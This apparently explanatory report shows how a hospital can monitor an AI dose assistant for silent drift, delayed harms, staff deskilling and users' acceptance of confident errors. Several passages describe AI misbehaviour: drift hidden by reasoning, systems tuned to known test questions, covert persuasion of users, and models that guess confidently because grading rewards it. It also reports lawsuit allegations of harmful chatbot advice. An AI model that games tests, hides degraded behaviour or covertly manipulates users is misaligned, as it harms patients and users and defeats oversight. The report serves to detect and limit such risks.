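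Suppose an update now causes six more questions to fail every time. If the team compared one night before the update with one night after it, they would expect about eight new failures and two new successes. If changes were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this lopsided would occur 5.5% of the time. Repeating each question on several nights removes much of the noise and could leave six new failures and no new successes, a result that would occur only 1.6% of the time under the same assumption. Comparing each question with itself is more sensitive than comparing overall scores because differences in difficulty between questions cancel out.

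*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, uses a simpler statistic that needs no answer key. It measures the share of requests for which two versions produce different types of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the question to a person. If the new version refuses 15 of the 500 questions that the old one answered, and nothing else changes, the drift is 3%. The change may be an improvement, so the statistic only identifies requests for the team to inspect. It also misses a change from "180 mg" to "1800 mg", because both outcomes are answers. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring correctness as well, and adding fresh questions to the fixed ones.

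An overall score can hide a serious change in one group. Suppose an update lowers the error rate for adults from 1.0% to 0.8%, leaves the rate for children at 2.8% and raises the rate for newborns from 5% to 15%. The overall rate falls slightly, from 1.2% to 1.1%, while the number of dangerous answers about newborns rises from 100 to 300 a year. Chishti and colleagues propose separate thresholds for each category of risk, and a "gate" that blocks an update if any category fails. They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition. The hospital would also need more questions about newborns than the five in its regression set.

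Kaplan found that reasoning can also hide drift. He trained two small open models on medical advice, part of it subtly harmful, to create drift of known strength. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning off, its answers became steadily worse as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning on, they barely changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful. Kaplan induced this drift deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often it happens in service. The hospital still has a reason to test with reasoning both on and off if its supplier might change that setting, as Anthropic did.

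The hospital could check its own monitoring by secretly replacing a few correct answers in the pharmacists' sample with plausible wrong ones and counting how many the pharmacists find.

Other tools try to identify which model a supplier is running. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites LLMmap, which uses eight prepared questions to distinguish 42 versions with more than 95% accuracy. This helps if a supplier has substituted another model. Drift within one model is a different problem, since the supplier may believe it is still serving the same one.

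### Checking live answers

Fixed questions cannot reveal that staff have begun to ask different ones. For that, the pharmacists need to check a random sample of the answers staff actually receive. Suppose they check 100 a week, and a silent update doubles the rate of dangerous answers from 1.2% to 2.4%. The number of answers they need is

n = [(a × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

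where p₀ is the old rate, p₁ is the new one, a is 1.645 for a 5% chance of a false alarm, and b is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting the change (the test's power). The result is about 660 answers, or 6.6 weeks of checking. Staff ask about 3,850 questions a week, so by then the update has produced about 300 extra dangerous answers.

The hospital would raise the alarm if it found 13 or more dangerous answers among the 660. It would expect 8 at the old rate and 16 at the new one. Cutting the chance of a false alarm from 5% to 1% would take about 1,010 answers, or ten weeks. Checking 500 answers a week would reduce the wait to 1.3 weeks and the extra dangerous answers to about 60, but the pharmacists' work would rise from 7 hours a week to 33.

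These figures treat the old rate as known, but the hospital's 95% interval for it ran from 0.4% to 2.0%. If the true rate was 2.0%, an unchanged assistant would set off the alarm more than half the time. If it was 0.4%, a doubling to 0.8% would almost never set it off. Improving the monitoring may therefore first require a more precise estimate of the old rate.

The calculation also assumes that the 660 answers all come after the update. The hospital doesn't know when a silent update will happen, so it has to keep checking for one. If it ran a separate test every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

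Factories have used control charts for this problem for a century. An inspector plots the number of faults in each batch and investigates any batch above a set limit. A common limit is three standard deviations above the average. For a weekly sample of 100 answers, of which 1.2% are dangerous on average, this means investigating any week with five or more dangerous answers.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, also accounts for smaller excesses that persist. Each week the hospital adds the number of dangerous answers to a running total and subtracts 2. If the total falls below zero, it resets to zero, and if it reaches 4, the hospital investigates. Weekly counts of 3, 3, 2, 3 and 3 never reach five, but the running total goes 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and triggers an investigation in the fifth week.

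The table compares three rules on the same 100 answers a week. All figures are averages, and the running total starts from zero.

| Rule for an alarm | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a doubling | Extra dangerous answers by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more in one week | 30 weeks | 4.6 weeks | 210 |
| 5 or more in one week | 137 weeks | 10.7 weeks | 490 |
| Running total reaches 4 | 187 weeks | 7.7 weeks | 350 |

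The running total detects the doubling sooner than a weekly limit of five and raises fewer false alarms. A weekly limit of four detects it sooner still, but the hospital would investigate a false alarm about every seven months. That may be acceptable, because an investigation takes a few days of work and each week of delay leads to about 46 more dangerous answers.

Sequential tests can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper bound on the error rate before deployment and a lower bound on the average rate since. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a set tolerance. This limit on false alarms holds however the inputs change.

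Using an upper bound on the old rate and adding a tolerance makes the alarm slower. With an upper bound of 2.0% and a tolerance of half a percentage point, the hospital would be unlikely ever to get an alarm at a rate of 2.4%. It would first have to estimate the old rate more precisely, for example by testing 5,000 different questions, which would lower the upper bound to about 1.5%. A late change also has little effect on the average since deployment. After 50 weeks at 1.2% and ten at 2.4%, the average is only 1.4%, so the hospital should start a new average after every known update.

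Zhang and colleagues also reduce the number of answers that people have to check. An automated judge labels all the answers, people label a few of them, and the difference between the two sets of labels on those few is used to correct the judge's overall rate. Suppose the judge flags 4% of one week's answers as dangerous. Pharmacists check 100 of that week's answers and find one dangerous answer, while the judge flagged three of the same 100. The correction is minus 2 percentage points, so the estimated rate is 2%. Because the team recalculates the correction from each week's checks, it remains valid on average even if an update changes the judge's error rates.

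The judge helps more when it agrees more closely with people. The judge in the earlier example caught 90% of dangerous answers and flagged 3% of the others. When 1.2% of answers are dangerous, most of its flags are false, and giving it full weight would make the estimate's variance about two and a half times that of the pharmacists' count alone. Zhang and colleagues set the weight from the data. The best weight for this judge is about 0.27, which reduces the variance by about 23%. The reduction is modest because dangerous answers are rare, but it would be larger with a judge that raised fewer false alarms.

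Changes in the inputs are much easier to detect, because the hospital can count questions in its log without a pharmacist. Staff normally ask about 38 questions a week about newborns. If the share of questions about newborns doubled, the weekly count would rise to about 77, far outside normal variation. The hospital can use such a change to choose which group to test next, although the change does not prove that the answers have become worse.

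None of this helps while the pharmacists cannot tell which answers were wrong, for example when harm appears months later. There is also little evidence from practice. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 publications presented a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 had no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production.

### Expiry dates and triggers

Since monitoring can miss a change, the assessment also needs an expiry date. The hospital can set the date by deciding how much harm it is prepared to risk from an undetected change. An unnoticed doubling adds about 46 dangerous answers a week, so if the hospital wants a full retest before these add up to 600, the assessment should expire after 13 weeks.

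Some events should end the assessment sooner:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier announces a new model | Repeat the full test before staff use it |
| The supplier changes the instructions, search, filters or reasoning setting | Run the regression set and fresh questions on whatever the change could affect |
| The weekly check raises an alarm | Check more answers at once and ask the supplier what changed |
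| The share of questions about newborns doubles | Recalculate the overall rate and test more questions about newborns |
| The formulary changes a dose | Correct the answer key and test questions about that drug |

Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar scheme for suppliers. A large shift in capability or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter would require an entry in a disclosure log. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations. They also warn that suppliers may tune their systems to known test questions while performance drifts elsewhere, which is another reason for the hospital to keep some of its questions private.

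Triggers that depend on announcements do not work when the supplier updates the system without announcing it. The hospital can use its contract to ask for notice of changes, or for a fixed version where the supplier offers one, but it still needs its own checks.

### Change plans agreed in advance

If every update to an AI medical device needed a new submission, manufacturers might put off improvements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore accepts a predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits together with the device. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current final guidance for AI devices, the plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and includes an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer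 can make those changes without a new submission for each one. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports on a study of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, and 72% of those plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for, including a way to notify users. But interest is spreading. In August 2026 the IMDRF, an international forum of regulators, published its own principles, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

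A plan of this kind suits changes that the manufacturer foresees and controls, but is less suited to a language model that another company updates without notice. The FDA raised this problem in August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not change its policy and was open for comment until 19 October. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asked how manufacturers should detect changes in models they buy from others. It also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards.

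In her commentary *Regulating a Moving Target*, the regulatory consultant Lenz (2026) points out that current US quality rules require new verification after a design change, but a generative system may drift without a distinct design change. She adds that the FDA has suggested similar trade-offs before, accepting less certainty early in return for more data later, but in her experience has been reluctant to make them. This trade-off makes sense only if the monitoring is fast enough. At 100 checked answers a week, the dose assistant's monitoring would let through hundreds of dangerous answers before it detected that their rate had doubled.

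Even if the dose assistant is not legally a medical device, the hospital can write a similar plan into its contract. For a monthly formulary update, for example, the plan could require the supplier to list every changed dose, and the pharmacists to check the assistant's answers to 200 different questions about the affected drugs before staff see the new version. If none of the answers is dangerously wrong, the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerously wrong answers about those drugs is 1.5%. If any is, the hospital keeps using the old version while the supplier investigates, unless the old doses are unsafe.

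## Estimating harms that appear late

The pharmacists' weekly checks count wrong answers. The risk assessment also has to estimate how many patients those answers injure, and the hospital may not find out for months. A clean record in the first 90 days could have any of these explanations:

| What is late | Invented example | Why the early record looks clean |
|---|---|---|
| The injury | The assistant recommends slightly too much of a drug that damages the kidneys over a year | Nobody is ill yet |
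| The recognition | An antibiotic dose is too low and the infection returns within a week, but a reviewer finds the reason only the next spring | The patient has already suffered, but staff put the relapse down to bad luck |
| The build-up | Nurses who look up every dose slowly forget how to calculate one | No single answer did any damage, so there is no incident to report |

Statisticians call an outcome censored when observation ends before anyone knows it. Suppose the hospital follows 100 patients who took the kidney drug. Two develop kidney damage in the first six months and 40 others move away. In the next six months, three of the remaining 58 develop it. Dividing 5 by 100 gives a yearly risk of 5%, but that treats the 40 who left as if they had stayed healthy all year. The Kaplan-Meier method, which dates from 1958, multiplies the chances of staying healthy through each period and counts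 only the patients still under observation:

98/100 × 55/58 = 0.93

The risk is therefore about 7%. The method assumes that the patients who left had the same risk as those who stayed. If some left because they felt ill and wanted a specialist kidney centre, even 7% is too low.

Reporting delay is the time from an answer until the hospital records the resulting harm. It includes the time the injury takes to develop and the time people take to notice it, connect it with the answer and file a report.

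### Correcting the count

A delay curve gives the share of harms that people will have recognised by a given time after the answer. With such a curve, the correction is one division:

estimated total = harms recorded so far / share expected to be recognised by now

The hospital takes one month's answers, about 16,700, and waits until each is 90 days old. By then it has recorded 10 harms. It estimates from its delay curve that 25% of harms are recognised within 90 days. The estimated total is therefore 10/0.25, or 40, so about 30 harms have yet to be recognised.

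The count of 10 is partly due to chance. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, the 95% confidence interval for the average count is 4.8 to 18.4. Dividing both ends by 0.25 gives about 19 to 74 harms.

If the hospital has recorded no harms, the average could still be as high as 3, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule for tests without failures. The upper bound on the total is then 3/0.25, or 12. If the month's answers injured four people, there is still a 32% chance (0.75⁴) that none of the injuries has come to light by day 90.

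The calculation works only if each answer was followed for the full 90 days. Suppose the hospital counted harms from all the answers of the past 90 days, including some given yesterday. If the share of harms recognized rises steadily to 25% over 90 days, the average for these answers is 12.5%, so 10 recorded harms imply 80 in total. Insurers make a similar correction for accidents that have happened but have not yet led to a claim.

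Delay also complicates the 13-week expiry date the hospital set for its assessment. By then, three-quarters of the harm from the earliest answers is still unrecognised, and the supplier may replace the model before the rest appears. The hospital should therefore store the model version and a patient identifier with every answer. Otherwise nobody will be able to trace a late injury to the system that gave the answer.

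### When nobody knows the delay curve

The 25% is the weakest number in the calculation. The same records give very different totals if it is wrong:

| Share recognised within 90 days | Total implied by 10 recorded harms | 95% range | Upper bound if none recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 to 37 | 6 |
| 25% | 40 | 19 to 74 | 12 |
| 10% | 100 | 48 to 184 | 30 |
| 5% | 200 | 96 to 368 | 60 |

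A new system has no history from which to draw the curve, and its early records are not a substitute. Suppose a month's answers cause either 20 harms, which staff recognise at a steady pace over 180 days, or 100 harms, which they recognise at a steady pace over 900 days. In both cases the hospital records about 10 harms in the first 90 days and about 10 in the next 90. It cannot tell the two cases apart until the seventh month, when the reports either stop or continue.

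Estimating the curve from the harms already recorded is an easy mistake. After 90 days, every recorded harm has a delay of 90 days or less, so it looks as if people recognise every harm within 90 days and no correction is necessary.

The hospital could use a reporting-delay curve from its older medication errors, for which it has the dates of both the error and the report. But a nurse who misreads a label may realise it the same day, whereas one who follows a plausible but wrong answer from the AI system has no reason to look back. The curve would then overstate how quickly the AI-related errors are reported, making the corrected total too low. That total also leaves out harms that nobody ever connects with a dose. If these make up 30% of the true total, the estimate of 40 should be 57.

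Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, describes the same kind of extrapolation for card fraud, where some customers report a false charge within days and others take months. He warns that it becomes unreliable if the reporting pattern shifts, and that the cases reported early may not be typical. Suppose a staff briefing makes nurses more alert, so they recognise 50% of all harms within 90 days instead of 25%. The hospital records 20 harms instead of 10. If it still divides by 25%, it estimates a total of 80, although the true number remains 40.

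If the team can justify only a range for the share, it should calculate the total for the whole range. With a share of 15% to 40%, 10 recorded harms are compatible with a total of 12 to 123.

### Loss of skill

A delay curve doesn't work for harm that builds up, because there is no single answer from which to measure the delay. The hospital has to measure what is changing, such as clinicians' skill. Most of the direct evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which endoscopists search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

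*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 endoscopists had an average of 28 years of experience.

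The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of examinations had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, which could have left doctors hurried or tired. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they may have changed their habits instead. According to the paper, examinations rose mainly because Poland's screening programme was suspended in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. The paper also includes the caveat that the largest falls, at the centres with the highest initial rates, may partly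 be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". Doctors practise less of what the software does reliably and turn their attention to other parts of the work, which becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the software is absent or wrong. In their published reply to this and other letters, the Polish researchers called their own study hypothesis-generating.

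Later research is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 Norwegian endoscopists work without AI, then with it, then without it again, for 5,013 examinations in all. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
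|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last, but this does not rule out a loss. The interval for the experienced group includes a fall to about 23%, and ordinary practice could have hidden a decline in the less experienced group over the roughly two years before the last phase. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided work over three years, according to the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), but the study covered one centre and the research team included developers of the software.

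Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in study design that may reconcile the results. The Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using AI by the last phase, whereas the Polish ones were still using it on other days, so a loss of skill may occur during use and fade afterwards. The hospital's situation is closer to the Polish one, because its nurses will use the assistant every day and have to manage without it during an outage, without months to recover first.

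The hospital can test this directly. Suppose that before the assistant launches, 50 nurses each work out ten doses unaided and get 95% right, and that their accuracy then falls by half a percentage point a month. After three months it is 93.5%, and repeating the test is unlikely to distinguish the decline from chance, which alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. After two years it is 83%, a drop the same test would easily detect. The hospital has to run the first test before launch because the baseline cannot be reconstructed later.

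Loss of skill can also make the incident record look better. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective paper without new data, argues that the most serious failures weaken the people and institutions that would have caught errors. Suppose the hospital's nurses become worse at recognising a wrong dose, and the share of harms recognised within 90 days drops from 25% to 15%. With 40 harms as before, the hospital would record 6 instead of 10, which would look to its managers like a 40% improvement.

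### Harm to users over many conversations

A chatbot for the general public can also affect its users' minds. On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Iowa alleges the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or themselves. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with parents or friends. Florida had filed the first state suit in June. Its allegations include impaired critical thinking and addiction among minors, according to Daily Sabah's *Florida sues OpenAI in first state-level case against ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI responds that ChatGPT has protections for young users and that teenagers use it for under 15 minutes a day on average.

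These are allegations, and even if courts accept them, an assessor cannot calculate a rate of harm from them. Lawyers select the cases in a complaint, and nobody has counted the similar users who came to no harm. An average of 15 minutes does not rule out harm either, since it could fall on a small minority who use the chatbot for hours. Such reports can also take years to appear, as when Florida sued three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

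A large experiment on a different effect found very little build-up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support for a specific proposal had moved about 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7). A single openly persuasive conversation moved it 21 points. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the covert effect.

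The main reason seems to be that the covert arguments rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen one. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations, but 40% of the group still hadn't seen a covert argument by the end. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it was about 0.06 standard deviations for them, still a sixth of the effect of one open conversation.

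The experiment is good evidence against assuming that small influences add up just because people use a system daily. It is much weaker evidence about dependence or delusions, where the user raises the subject, returns to it for hours and may want the chatbot to agree. An assessor worried about those harms needs to follow heavy users in particular, because averaging over all users would dilute the effect, as it did here.

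### Evidence that arrives sooner

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the harm appears. The blood level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, usually rises before a patient with kidney damage feels ill. If past records show that one in ten patients with a certain rise goes on to lasting damage, a hospital with 50 such patients can predict about five cases of lasting damage, months before the incident reports arrive. The prediction depends on that one-in-ten rate, so the hospital should recheck the rate as outcomes come in.

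Reports of near misses also arrive early. A near miss is an error that someone catches before it hurts anyone, such as a tenfold dose that a pharmacist stops. The reports show which errors occur, but a fall in their number can mean that staff are catching fewer errors. Suppose the assistant's answers lead to 100 wrong prescriptions a month. If staff catch 80, the hospital gets 80 near-miss reports and 20 patients receive a wrong dose. If staff become less careful and catch only 50, the reports fall to 50 and the number of patients who receive a wrong dose rises to 50. A manager who measured danger by the number of reports would conclude that the wards had become safer. The hospital can avoid this mistake by comparing the number of reports with the number of wrong answers estimated from the pharmacists' random sample.

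Software can also watch for indirect signs. Solozobov lists seven kinds of proxy, including changes in the inputs, falling model confidence, disagreement between models, and more complaints or manual reviews. He tested three of them on 590,540 real card transactions, adding artificial changes to the data and simulating delays of 30 to 180 days before the true outcomes became known. The combined proxies detected every change that altered the inputs, but none that altered only the right answers.

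The experiment used a deliberately simple fraud model and weights that Solozobov chose by judgement, so its detection rates do not apply to a hospital. The blind spot follows from logic, so it exists there too. When a safety notice halves a maximum dose, the questions and answers stay the same, so software that monitors only those cannot detect the change.

Drug regulators have long experience with harms that nobody saw in testing. Since the thalidomide disaster of the early 1960s, they have collected reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients, and they search these for combinations that occur more often than expected. The hospital can do the same with its incident reports:

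| Reports about | All reports | Kidney injury | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses that staff looked up with the assistant | 400 | 24 | 6% |
| Other doses | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |

Kidney injury is three times as common among reports about the assistant as among other reports, which drug-safety specialists call a proportional reporting ratio of three. This does not mean that the assistant triples the risk, because staff may consult it mostly about patients whose kidneys are already weak, or may report kidney injuries more readily after a warning. The hospital can use the ratio to decide what to investigate, but it must compare actual patients to estimate the risk.

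For that comparison, the hospital could draw lots to decide which wards get the assistant first. Suppose that within a year, 130 of 5,000 patients on those wards develop kidney damage, compared with 100 of 5,000 on the others. That is 30 extra cases on the wards with the assistant, with a 95% range from almost none to about 60. The range is wider if the wards differ for other reasons. This method takes a year, but it counts injuries that nobody thought to blame on the assistant, which incident reports cannot do.

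In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms, then counted the cancers that surfaced between screening rounds (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). They found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported reading was no worse. They did not measure deaths from breast cancer, which would take even longer.

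A comparison group can mislead if the AI has affected it too. In the Polish centres, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without, so the AI appeared to add about 3 percentage points. Before the AI was introduced, the same endoscopists had found them in 28.4%. If the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% was a real loss of skill, the AI made up for only part of a decline it had caused. The hospital's comparison wards should therefore have staff who do not use the assistant elsewhere, and the records should begin before its launch.

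## Measuring how often users accept confident errors

If a hospital's AI assistant displays a wrong dose, the error harms a patient only if someone acts on it. Whether a nurse does so depends partly on how sure the assistant seems. The hospital therefore needs to know how well the assistant's confidence matches its accuracy, and how often staff accept its wrong answers.

### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to weather forecasting. It rains on about 70% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

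To test the dose assistant, the hospital has it attach a percentage to each of 1,000 answers, which the pharmacists then check. In this test, any departure from the formulary counts as wrong, even one too small to be dangerous. The results are invented:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 700 | 672 | 96% | 3 points |
| 90% | 200 | 164 | 82% | 8 points |
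| 70% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 15 points |

The assistant is overconfident at every level. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps (ignoring their direction) and weights each by its share of the answers:

0.70 × 3 + 0.20 × 8 + 0.10 × 15 = 5.2 percentage points.

Confidence figures can have a low calibration error without being useful. This assistant is right 89.1% of the time, so if it attached "89%" to every answer, its calibration error would be almost zero, but nurses could not tell which answers to check. The figures in the table do help nurses decide which to check, because the 100 least confident answers contain 45 of the 109 errors.

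Even a well-calibrated assistant would make some confident errors. At 200,000 questions a year, the assistant gives 140,000 answers at 99% confidence, and 5,600 of them are wrong. With perfect calibration, 1,400 would still be wrong. If the assistant shows no percentages on the wards, nurses can judge its confidence only from its wording, so the pharmacists should also check whether hedged answers are wrong more often than firm ones.

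### Why grading rewards guessing

Language models are often well calibrated after the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. Kalai and colleagues point out that the later training that turns them into assistants can make them less well calibrated, and they reproduce OpenAI's charts of this change in GPT-4. They also explain that models keep guessing because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns an average of 0.3 points more than "I don't know", so developers who choose the version with the highest score will tend to choose one that guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

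They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

Suppose the hospital wants an answer only when it is at least 98% likely to be right, so it sets a penalty of 49 points for each wrong answer. The assistant would follow this rule by answering the 700 questions on which it states 99% confidence, but its real accuracy on them is 96%. It would score 0.96 − 0.04 × 49, or −1 point per answer, so its overconfidence would lead it to answer questions it would do better to refuse.

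Current models seem to have this problem. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions, with the scoring rule stated in each. The models declined more questions as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question. These models date from 2025, and newer ones are more capable, but a model can become more accurate without becoming better calibrated. The hospital should run the test on its own assistant, with questions about doses.

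Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy, having the model answer twice and decline if the answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lost some right answers, so it lowered scores under ordinary grading and raised them when the questions stated a penalty. Like a majority vote, it would not help with the three questions on which the dose assistant failed every time. The experiment supports the claim that grading discourages caution, but does not measure how much of today's overconfidence comes from grading.

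### From wrong answers to wrong doses

The error acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that a user or reviewer acts on. The number of dangerous answers that staff act on is

questions × error rate × error acceptance rate.

The hospital's assistant gives 200,000 × 0.012 = 2,400 dangerous answers a year. Staff act on 480 of them if reviewers catch 80%, and on 1,920 if reviewers catch only 20%. The assistant is the same in both cases, so the hospital can't find out which figure applies by testing the assistant alone. An assessor who writes "a nurse checks every answer" and assumes that she catches 80% could understate the harm fourfold if she actually catches 20%.

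Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1990s under the name automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. They distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. A nurse makes the first kind of error if she gives a tenfold dose on the assistant's advice, and the second if she overlooks a dangerous drug interaction because the assistant did not flag it. The hospital has to test for both, since an answer can give the right dose but omit an important warning.

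### How often people follow wrong advice

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Participants with access to a chatbot could consult or ignore it. On about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, the chatbot gave the tempting wrong answer with a short explanation.

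In Study 1, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. When they consulted it and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 80% of the time. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who had faced more wrong answers were not clearly less confident.

The 80% applies only to wrong answers that people asked for. They consulted the chatbot on 53% of the puzzles it was set to get wrong, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of them. The hospital counts answers that the assistant has given, so the 80% is the closer comparison. But it overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the same tempting answer by themselves. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

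People who reject a wrong answer may still not find the right one. Across all three studies, people who saw a wrong answer from the chatbot followed it 73% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time. With a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle, they rejected it and solved the puzzle 6% of the time, and rejected it but got the puzzle wrong 14% of the time, so most rejections still ended in a mistake. The hospital should therefore count an error as caught only if the patient would have received the right dose.

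An unsure nurse can also phone the pharmacist, and an assistant that always has an answer may make her less likely to call. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people. They chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong, about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. When no money was at stake, access to the AI reduced correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

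If the dose assistant had a similar effect, the hospital would lose an existing safeguard. The effect could be quite different in size, though, because the AI in these experiments was designed to be wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

### Stakes, feedback and checking

People rely on wrong advice less when money is at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and charged them 10 cents for each wrong one. In the first experiment with these payments, people with access to the AI consulted it less, and their right answers rose from 10% to 17%. People with neither the AI nor the payments got 28% right. In Shaw and Nave's third study, some participants received a payment and a lottery entry for each right answer, and were told at once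 whether each answer was right. They followed 58% of the wrong answers they saw, while the other participants followed 80%. Because Shaw and Nave combined money with feedback, their result does not show which helped.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback by itself. Students answered questions about science, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer. For some students it was right in all of the first four conversations, and for others it was wrong in all four. It then disagreed with the student about a fifth question. The table gives the share of students who adopted its answer to that question:

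| Student's own answer to the fifth question | Feedback after each conversation | Assistant previously always right | Assistant previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure, and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure, and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students relied on the assistant about equally whether it had always been right or always been wrong (the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). Feedback made them rely much less on the bad assistant, but did not fully protect those who were unsure. Of these students, 61% still adopted its answer, compared with the roughly 40% the researchers expected to switch by chance. The assistant was instructed to persuade, so one that makes honest mistakes may be less convincing.

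Nurses will usually be in the position of the students without feedback, because the harm from a slightly wrong dose may take months to appear.

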